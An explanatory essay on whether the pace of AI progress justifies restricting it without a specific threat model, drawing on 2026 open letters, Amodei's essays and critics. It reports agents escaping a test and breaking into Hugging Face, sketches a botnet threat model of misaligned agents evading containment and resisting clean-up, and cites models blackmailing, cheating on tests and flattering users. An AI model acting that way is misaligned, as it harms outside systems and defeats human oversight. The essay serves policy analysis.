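# Is rapid AI progress reason enough to restrict it, without a specific threat model?

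## What a threat model is, and what the 2026 calls to slow AI rest on

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release more capable models every few months, and since 2023 researchers, executives and campaigners have publicly urged companies or governments to slow AI development. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter to the US government about the speed of progress. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a longer case for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

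Some people who want restraint describe a particular danger, such as a cyberattack by AI systems that nobody can stop. Others make the argument from pace. They say companies are building AI systems faster than anyone learns to understand or control them, and that this is reason enough to restrict the work, whatever form the harm takes. Critics answer that nobody can test a claim that doesn't explain how the harm would happen, and that such a claim gives regulators no particular danger to address.

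The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. Two remedies come up repeatedly: pacing, which limits how fast frontier capabilities improve, and a pause, which temporarily stops them from improving.

### Threat models and less detailed claims

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and how bad the result is. Amodei's essay contains material for one. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on computers with little supervision) escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei considers what a more capable group of agents might do if it were equally misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

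In general terms, with details filled in from the incident, the threat model starts with a large group of cooperating agents. Their developers set them a task, and the agents find that attacking outside computers helps them score well on it. They get past the limits of their test environment, take over machines across the internet and join them into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. They keep control of the machines when the owners try to clear them. Amodei puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and worries that agents could be capable of causing it within six to twelve months.

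Each part of that account raises a question that can be investigated: whether agents attack targets nobody gave them, whether they can keep control of a machine once its owner has noticed, and what the clean-up would cost. Amodei's own paragraph on the case gives the cause and the damage but omits most of the steps between them. A complete threat model can still describe something very unlikely, and much of the argument about AI risk goes wrong by confusing how detailed a threat model is with how probable it is.

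Most claims about AI risk are less detailed than this. A speaker may name only a type of outcome, as Amodei does early in the essay, where his list includes losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. "Loss of control" describes an outcome but not how it would happen.

A speaker may instead name a property of the technology, for example that it advances faster than oversight does. That would make many kinds of harm harder to catch, but the claim doesn't specify a particular harm or how it would happen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this kind of argument in an interview reported by CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). He said companies may have to pace development so that society has time "to harden around these new capability levels".

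The least specific calls appeal to unknown dangers. *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), a Financial Times column that ran in The Irish Times, argues that a slowdown is rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain", though it also mentions the more familiar dangers of designer pandemics and damaged infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, asked David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, what lay behind the July letter. Krueger guessed that for many people it was "just a general sense of uneasiness" with many contributing causes.

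That makes four degrees of detail: a mechanism with its steps, a class of outcome, a property of the technology, and unknown dangers. The argument from pace belongs to the third. Its supporters claim to know that two rates differ, unlike people who appeal only to the unknown.

### Danger, restriction and remedy

People on every side confuse three separate questions: whether a danger is real, whether it justifies restriction, and which restriction to choose. Someone may think the danger is real and still oppose any limit, because its drawbacks would be too great or because only the careful would obey it. Others may want a limit but disagree with every current proposal.

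Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, signed the July letter. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), he said he did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. CNN's headline described employees as "calling for a slowdown", but the letter does not call for one.

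In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the risks serious and wants a slower pace, but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate objections. If a pause is only infeasible, because authoritarian states would carry on, then a pause that bound everyone might still be right. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it. Amodei's other grounds, the benefits of AI and a belief that companies can build it safely, would count against even a pause that everyone joined.

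### Recursive self-improvement

Both 2026 documents rely on the idea that the speed will come from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of producing a new model, from having the ideas and writing the code to running the experiments and judging the results. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) describes a loop in which version one of a model produces a faster and more capable version two, which produces a still better version three, and the gains grow with each round.

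The term "recursive self-improvement" covers a range of meanings, which explains some apparent contradictions. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) used it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said the company had not reached that point. By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are consistent if the later one refers to AI doing a growing share of the research while people still direct it. Anthropic had described three possible futures: technical and infrastructure limits slow progress, AI automates more and more of the work under human direction, or AI develops its own successors with full autonomy. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), the company considered the second future the most likely, and many observers stressed that today's coding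 agents, which respond to requests from human engineers, are still far from running a research programme.

It is uncertain how soon AI might be able to build its own successors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance at 60% that an AI system will be able to do so with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Hindustan Times article also lists reasons to expect obstacles. Building a frontier model takes many specialist jobs, from finding training data to checking the finished system for harmful behaviour, and AI does some of them far better than others. It may be a while, for example, before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

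The loop adds to the argument from pace a reason to expect the gap between capability and oversight to widen, whereas a graph of past progress could show only that the gap had existed. Human researchers limit the speed of progress because they need time to think and there are only so many of them. They also notice when a model behaves strangely. A loop without them removes that limit and weakens that check, while the outsiders who must understand the result still work at human speed.

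The self-improvement loop also provides part of a mechanism. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its June piece that small misalignments visible today could compound over successive generations of self-improving systems and become harder to detect and control. This warning includes a cause and a sequence of steps but no specific outcome, so it is perhaps half a threat model. It also shows that the line between a property of the technology and a mechanism is not sharp.

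### The July letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed it (Stan, 2026), and by 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, as well as Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

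The text is two paragraphs and a request. Taken apart, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Nobody can predict well how much this will speed things up, but there is a real risk that capability "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".
3. Industry, government and society may therefore need the option to buy time, in order to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
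4. Competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.
5. The world at present has neither the technical nor the governance tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose.

The signatories conclude by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to pace development later, but they do not ask any company to slow down now or specify a capability level or date at which pacing should begin. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause and were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

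The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, made a quite different appeal. It called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It cited the race to build systems that nobody could understand, along with bad outcomes including propaganda, mass job losses and loss of control over civilisation.

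None of the five steps in the 2026 letter contains an actor who does harm, a sequence of events or a final state of the world. The nearest thing is the phrase "emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that readers would take this to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had contributed to the text, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

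So the letter rests mostly on pace, but the personal comments some signatories added to *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that they had more specific concerns. Dawn Song of Meta wrote about agents that find and exploit software flaws and could enable cyberattacks at scale. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI in a runaway reaction, and about what people must do to survive it. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wrote about the time it takes to understand changes across a whole society. These are different harms with different causes. The agreement may support the pace premise, since people with very different fears all found they needed it. It is equally possible that each signatory supplied a private threat model and that the shared sentence persuaded nobody by itself. The letter doesn't show which reading is right, partly because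 it asks only for an option to slow down later, which needs much less justification than a slowdown.

### The September essay

Amodei, who heads the frontier company Anthropic, asks for more and gives more detail. In an essay that Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported on 12 September, he writes that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. His second is the Hugging Face incident, along with similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

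The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Infobae notes that this would require an antitrust exemption from the US government, since competitors may not otherwise make such agreements.
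- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) describes four ascending levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One proposal is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles.

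Under pacing in this sense, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The November follow-up turns the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

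Amodei's botnet forecast needs both of his reasons. The incident is evidence about disposition, because agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. The speed of progress is the basis for estimating when agents with that disposition might be able to do great damage. Without the incident, the forecast would reduce to the general worry that capability could outrun control, which is close to the July letter. The incident itself, as Amodei concedes, hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, so the forecast also depends on the acceleration. Pace is therefore one premise in a threat model here, and a critic could challenge the forecast on either the agents' disposition or the speed of progress.

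The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a looser argument from the same materials that month. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called recent model behaviour a warning shot. They wrote that if researchers could not reliably keep models from going rogue, much of the country's digital infrastructure was at risk, and coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They did not explain how such behaviour would lead to that kind of outcome.

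### Whether pace is enough

For decades, chess programs have played better than any human can follow, but their progress alarmed hardly anyone because they can do little except play chess. The argument for restricting AI because it is advancing faster than people can understand it therefore needs at least one more premise, that the systems could do serious damage in some way. If that premise is enough, the argument stands without a threat model, and its supporters don't need to describe a specific danger such as a botnet. If the argument persuades people only because they already have a botnet or an engineered pandemic in mind, it depends on unstated threat models, and critics and regulators should examine those.

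## Why critics ask for a specific mechanism of harm

Critics ask for a mechanism for different reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee where a technology like AI leads, so no particular story of disaster should persuade anyone. Other critics want claims that people can check before a government acts on them. Some also point out that anyone worried about speed alone would have opposed printing and electricity. Answering one of these objections doesn't answer the others, and some of them apply to detailed threat models as much as to vague warnings.

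### Cowen's case from ignorance

People alive today have known very little radical technological change and can hardly imagine it, according to Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. The essay's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
2. Every specific prediction about AI, including human extinction, is therefore improbable.
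3. The stable world that people might hope to keep is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it.
4. AI offers immense benefits, and if Americans wait, China may take the lead.

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge". He also warns that a disaster is easier to describe than a complicated, coherent world, because destroying things is easier than creating them, and that people who spend long enough imagining the future talk themselves into pessimism. He does not oppose work on making AI safe, and has funded some of it. But according to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI have not made a convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom to avert an uncertain danger.

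The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the second step in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. In his example, if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that the ship was harmless. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want and put the danger at 1% because only one of them is killing everyone. The items are not equally likely, and a cleverer person could always make the list longer.

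Cowen's second step also overlooks how small risks add up. If thirty routes to disaster are mutually exclusive and each has a 1% chance, the chance of disaster is 30%. In *#18 David Thorstad*, a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, the philosopher David Thorstad, who is himself sceptical of high risk estimates, says that for each fairly specific cause of death, he believes he won't die of it, yet he will die of one of them. The argument from pace doesn't depend on any one route to disaster, much as a weak chess player can expect to lose without knowing the moves. Cowen's doubts therefore weaken it less than they weaken a detailed threat model.

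Cowen could argue from history that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human species has arisen about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. His account of human evolution is loose, but he uses it only to show how much the estimate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar. Neither record is useful evidence until someone explains why AI is more like a printing press than a new species, or the reverse.

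Alexander also claims that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" This rule fails when it is applied to more than one statement. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors also has no idea whether they are both greeblic and plonkish, so that statement gets 50% too. But if both probabilities are 50%, the probability that bloxors are greeblic but not plonkish is zero, and someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to be certain that any greeblic bloxor is plonkish.

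The starship raises the same difficulty. The aliens might kill everyone, ignore Earth and settle Venus, or buy some uranium and leave. These outcomes exclude one another, so they can't each have a 50% chance. Anyone applying the rule must first decide which two possibilities to weigh equally, and ignorance can't settle that, for the reason Alexander himself gives when he objects to counting scenarios. His estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction doesn't depend on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length. The more modest claim that ignorance alone justifies neither a low probability nor a high one still holds.

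Cowen still has a good reply to people who appeal only to unknown dangers. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that staying safely on the ground is not an option. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of holding it back either, so uncertainty gives no reason to restrict it unless one choice is easier to reverse.

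Cowen doesn't stay agnostic in his essay, though. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and rules out international cooperation. A consistent agnostic would have to give up those forecasts along with the forecasts of doom. The argument from pace also requires less foresight than the arguments Cowen criticizes, because it begins with two rates that people can try to measure now.

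### Claims that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from what a government owes the people it restrains. Their 2024 essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, can be put in three premises:

1. A state that limits people's freedom must give reasons that those people could assess.
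2. A forecaster can justify the probability of a catastrophe by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good record of forecasting.
3. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have none of these.

Insurers can price a driver's risk because they have data on thousands of similar drivers. Forecasters looking for cases similar to AI extinction have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine, so they argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability of AI extinction to justify restricting AI.

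Theory can sometimes replace experience. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, which let them estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and government.

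That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasting specialists' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The pseudonymous blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts in another survey put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

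Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' results on other questions can show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing reliably who was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

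Their setup makes the problem look harder than it is. A tester could give both forecasters the same thousand questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. About five of the events would happen, while the second forecaster's numbers would imply ten, a large enough difference to be informative. A harder problem, which the essay also raises, is that skill at forecasting ordinary events, such as elections, may not carry over to an event unlike any before it, such as an alien landing.

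There is also reason to expect the top estimates to be too high, because when people rank many threats using poor estimates, the ones they overestimated move up the list. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) gives an example in which one threat has a true chance of 0.25% and another has a true chance of 1%. An evaluator who puts the first at 2% and the second at 1.1% will worry more about the first, even though it is less likely. Errors are larger for more uncertain threats, so speculative dangers tend to rise above well-studied ones.

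titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks a hundred threats, most of them tiny, and whose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of up to a hundred. The median result was that the evaluator overestimated the top threat about 60,000 times over. The direction of this effect is hard to dispute. Its size comes mostly from the assumed errors, because the most extreme upward error among a hundred of that size would be a factor of about 100,000. titotal inferred the size of the errors from how much experts disagree, and says that the result could be off by orders of magnitude.

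Another problem, noted by one reader of AI as Normal Technology, is that any single number for the risk from AI already includes a guess about how much people will do to prevent it. People create the danger, and developers try to make their products controllable even without new laws, so a legislator can't tell from the number what a new law would change. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on people, so astronomers can calculate the danger first and then ask what a defence would achieve.

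The argument from pace doesn't include a probability, so these faults don't apply to it directly. But anyone who wants a burdensome restriction has to show that the danger is large enough to justify it, and an argument with neither a number nor a mechanism doesn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Several readers objected that nobody could know this if, as they argue, the risk is impossible to estimate.

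### What a vague claim can still predict

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting site Metaculus defends putting numbers on risks. Hickman writes that people make claims about the future whether or not they quantify them, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Forecasters who disagree about extinction can also say how nearer events would change their minds. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the sceptic would move to one in a thousand and the worried person only to 10.2%. The sceptic would move further because they had given such an attack a 1% chance, while the worried person had expected it.

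The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the danger to one in a thousand already implies a danger of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but the error supports her argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

The argument from pace can make predictions of this kind. If capability is advancing faster than oversight, outside evaluators should need longer to examine a model than the company takes to release the next one, and developers should keep finding dangerous abilities after release that they missed before it. If evaluators start to catch up, the claim is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts about AI's performance and economic effects, so they have no objection in principle to evidence like this. But it would confirm only that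 the gap exists, without showing how much harm the gap could do.

Critics have also called much more detailed accounts untestable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will acquire alien preferences, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the company Mechanize, complain that the book argues through parables. The chapter with the main argument contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and a longer story about an invented AI named Mink. One of the book's three parts is a story about another invented AI, named Sable.

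Critics want a theory of harm that makes predictions about AI systems that already exist. They say that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence, but that no observation could refute a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems. The story of Sable describes one AI's whole path to catastrophe, which supplies a mechanism but does not satisfy these critics. A modest claim about evaluators falling behind meets their standard better.

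The two sides disagree even about what the existing evidence means. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, and treat them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices. They wrote in November 2025 that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. The Hugging Face break-in eight months later alarmed many people but involved no plot to kill anyone. Either theory can explain the incident, which is a weakness in both.

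One commenter on the essay objected that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence now proves little. That may well be right, and Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk could come too late. But it is hard to see how a government could tell a true claim that nobody can test in time from the many untestable claims that are false.

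### Thorstad's "regression to the inscrutable"

Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, thinks that people worried about extinction have moved from dangers that scientists can study to ones they can't. He calls this "regression to the inscrutable". In a passage that Pierson and Gibert quote, he says that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence) place growing confidence in "the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". Researchers studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war closely, and found that none was likely to kill everyone. Concern then shifted to engineered pandemics and future AI, for which there is much less evidence.

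Pierson and Gibert suggest an innocent explanation. If researchers rule out the dangers they can study, any remaining danger must come from the ones they can't. Thorstad accepts this reasoning only for someone who already has good reason to think the total risk is high. Suppose a person gives ten possible causes of extinction a 1% chance each, for a total of nearly 10%, and researchers then rule out eight of them. The total should fall to about 2%. To keep it near 10%, the person would have to raise the two remaining causes to about 5% each, despite having no new evidence about either.

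Thorstad also argues that the repeated failures should lower confidence in the remaining claims. This argument is less convincing as applied to the technology itself. Humanity has survived alongside asteroids and volcanoes for its whole history, which is strong evidence that they rarely cause extinctions, but it has no long experience with advanced AI. The failures are better evidence about the judgment of the people who raise alarms. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky once feared self-replicating nanobots so much that he founded an institute to build superintelligence as the only defence, and later decided that superintelligence would kill everyone.

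Thorstad's charge suggests a way to tell whether someone who argues from the pace of AI progress is retreating from a failed threat model. If researchers showed that AI agents couldn't keep control of hijacked computers once the owners had noticed, someone whose worry rested on Amodei's botnet should worry less about AI overall. If they say the danger is just as great because AI is moving so fast, either the botnet was never their real reason or they are making the retreat Thorstad describes. Thorstad worries about autonomous weapons, deepfakes and fraud, and thinks these are reason enough for concern about AI without appealing to extinction.

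### Ord's number for the unforeseen

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen dangers of human making will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That is about 33 times the risk he assigns to nuclear war, which surprised the blogger MichaelA in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Ord puts the total risk from all sources at one in six. Of those roughly 17 percentage points, about ten come from AI that doesn't share human values and three from engineered pandemics, according to *Critical Review of The Precipice*.

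Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the range for unforeseen dangers runs from about 1% to 10%. MichaelA doubts that anyone knows even the order of magnitude. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction?* (2020) describes Ord's method for the AI estimate as "pulling a guess out of a hat". For AI, Ord could at least cite a survey of when experts expected general AI to arrive, but nobody can survey experts about a technology that no one has thought of.

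Estimates like Ord's 1 in 30 are usually supported with history. Scientists listing the threats to humanity in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. They would also have missed engineered viruses. So the next hundred years will very likely bring dangers missing from today's lists. But Ord's estimate also depends on the chance that one of those dangers destroys humanity's future. If a new danger is nearly certain to appear, 1 in 30 implies that this chance is about 3%. The past century doesn't help to estimate it. None of the new dangers caused an existential catastrophe, but that was the likely outcome whether the true figure was 3% or 0.03%.

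That doesn't make zero a better estimate. Leaving unforeseen dangers out of the total amounts to assuming they don't exist, and the scientists of 1930 would have been wrong to assume that. Thorstad suggests it is more honest to use a range of probabilities, or plans that work tolerably across many different futures, as governments and oil companies do when they look fifty years ahead. A range from almost nothing to several per cent would be defensible here, but it is too wide to settle whether a costly restriction is worthwhile.

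In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the study of existential risk for relying on simplistic models built around threats. If they are right, a critic who insists on one named mechanism may overlook harms that come from several ordinary failures at once. Researchers could still investigate those failures and how they combine, which they cannot do with harms no one has foreseen.

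### Printing, electricity and proving too much

Critics object that the argument from pace proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Cowen mocks this reasoning with an imaginary opponent of fire who warns that everything will burn. More seriously, printing and electricity spread before anyone understood what they would do to society, and it would have been a mistake to hold them back for that reason. If the argument from pace doesn't distinguish AI from these inventions, it can't be a sufficient reason to restrict AI.

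Defenders of restraint might dispute that it would have been a mistake. Cowen connects the printing press with Europe's wars of religion and would still choose to have it, but choosing whether to have the press is different from choosing how fast to adopt it. Electricity is a better case for the critics. Governments did restrict it, with wiring codes and inspections, and those rules dealt with fires and shocks, whose mechanisms people already understood.

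Barnett and colleagues argue that earlier technologies such as cars, planes and electricity turned out well because engineers made them safer by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong. They say companies have made language models more controllable in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence allows only one try, because a failure would leave nobody to fix it. Barnett and colleagues answer that AIs will pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can observe and correct problems.

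That answer depends on speed, because intermediate stages help only if each lasts long enough for people to find and fix faults. People who argue from pace think the stages may be too short. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI stopped, think speed matters much less. They compare AIs to dragons that will turn on their owners once fully grown, however long they take to grow. So the critics who trust in gradual improvement have more in common with people who argue from pace than with Yudkowsky and Soares, whom they criticise. The critics and the people who argue from pace disagree mainly about how much time the stages will allow.

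The other way to resist the objection is to name features that set AI apart. Defenders usually mention generality, agency and the automation of AI research. Generality does little to distinguish AI, since electricity powers everything from lamps to hospitals and a press can print any text. Agency distinguishes AI much more clearly. People choose what a press prints, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a target nobody had assigned to them. Automating AI research would also set AI apart, because an AI would then design its own successor, whereas printed books only helped human engineers design better presses.

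Anyone who argues for restriction by citing AI's agency or its use in automating research has begun to build a threat model. Agency concerns who or what might cause the harm, and automated research supplies some of the steps by which people could lose control. The model still lacks an account of how bad the result would be. Electricity is therefore a counterexample to the claim that rapid progress alone justifies restriction, because defenders of that claim can distinguish AI from electricity only by adding something other than speed.

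This is a smaller loss for people who want restraint than it may seem, because researchers can measure how often agents exceed their instructions and how much of AI research still needs people. The additions can therefore be tested in the way Barnett and colleagues ask. The results would also bear on the dispute over reference classes. Cowen's comparison with the printing press looks reasonable if AI systems keep doing only what people direct them to do, but the history of inventions becomes less reassuring the more they choose their own targets and design their own successors.

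## Predicting a bad outcome without predicting the path to it

Some arguments about AI name a source of danger but don't describe how the harm would happen. They are more specific than the argument from the pace of progress, but less specific than a threat model. Their defenders think the missing steps don't matter, and usually use chess to illustrate this.

### The chess argument

An amateur playing the chess program Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its moves. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, applying this idea to the whole world. He compares the world to a larger chessboard and says that if machines one day make better moves on it than people do, "the assumption is that at some point we will lose".

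The argument needs three premises:

1. The AI and humanity want incompatible outcomes.
2. Skill at choosing actions largely decides who gets their way.
3. The AI is far more skilled than people are.

If all three are true, being unable to describe the path to a bad outcome does not weaken the prediction of it. A player who could predict Stockfish's moves could play them, and would be as strong as Stockfish.

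The outcome is predictable only if the gap in skill is large. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player 100 points behind should get 36% of the points, and a player 400 points behind should get 9%. An amateur rated 1100 should get less than one point in a million games against Stockfish, which is rated about 3550. If AI were only slightly more skilled than people, the outcome would be uncertain.

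Chess ratings also summarise the results of earlier games. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a more capable machine, so anyone applying the argument to AI has to support each premise another way.

The rules of chess guarantee the first premise, because one player can win only if the other loses. MIRI argues that a superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability, would come into conflict with them whatever its goals were. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people might switch the AI off or build a rival. MIRI says that nobody can predict which goals such an AI would have, but that most possible goals would be fatal for humanity, as most lottery tickets lose.

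The lottery comparison works only if training picks goals more or less at random. Developers try to select for helpful behaviour, and counting the possible goals doesn't show how often those attempts fail. The first premise therefore needs evidence about how training shapes what AI systems pursue.

### Noughts and crosses

Skill stops mattering in noughts and crosses once both players know the basic strategy, because either can force a draw. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, mentions that a machine might get round this limit by turning its circuits into a radio, reaching the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

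*Rich domain* calls a domain rich if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use its known rules to show that some outcome is impossible. Noughts and crosses on paper is at the bottom of the scale, chess and Go are higher, and the real world is at the top. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that even a chess game is rich when people play it in a real room, since a player can bribe the referee or drug the opponent.

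This makes the second premise more plausible for the world than for a simple game. But people can also act outside the game, for example by cutting off the machine's electricity. An unlimited range of possible moves doesn't show which side will benefit more.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players normally start with equal forces, whereas people currently control nearly all the world's resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, whose rating is roughly 1100, tested how far extra pieces could make up for a lack of skill by playing Stockfish with some of the program's pieces removed. Stockfish won only one game in ten without its queen and about half without its bishops. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about fifty games to get a first win. titotal concluded that people could beat any AI, however intelligent, with a large enough advantage in resources.

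Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that Stockfish was a poor choice for the experiment because it looks for moves that would work best against a perfect opponent. A grandmaster who starts without a queen against a beginner would instead set traps and keep the position complicated. Programmers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against people who make mistakes.

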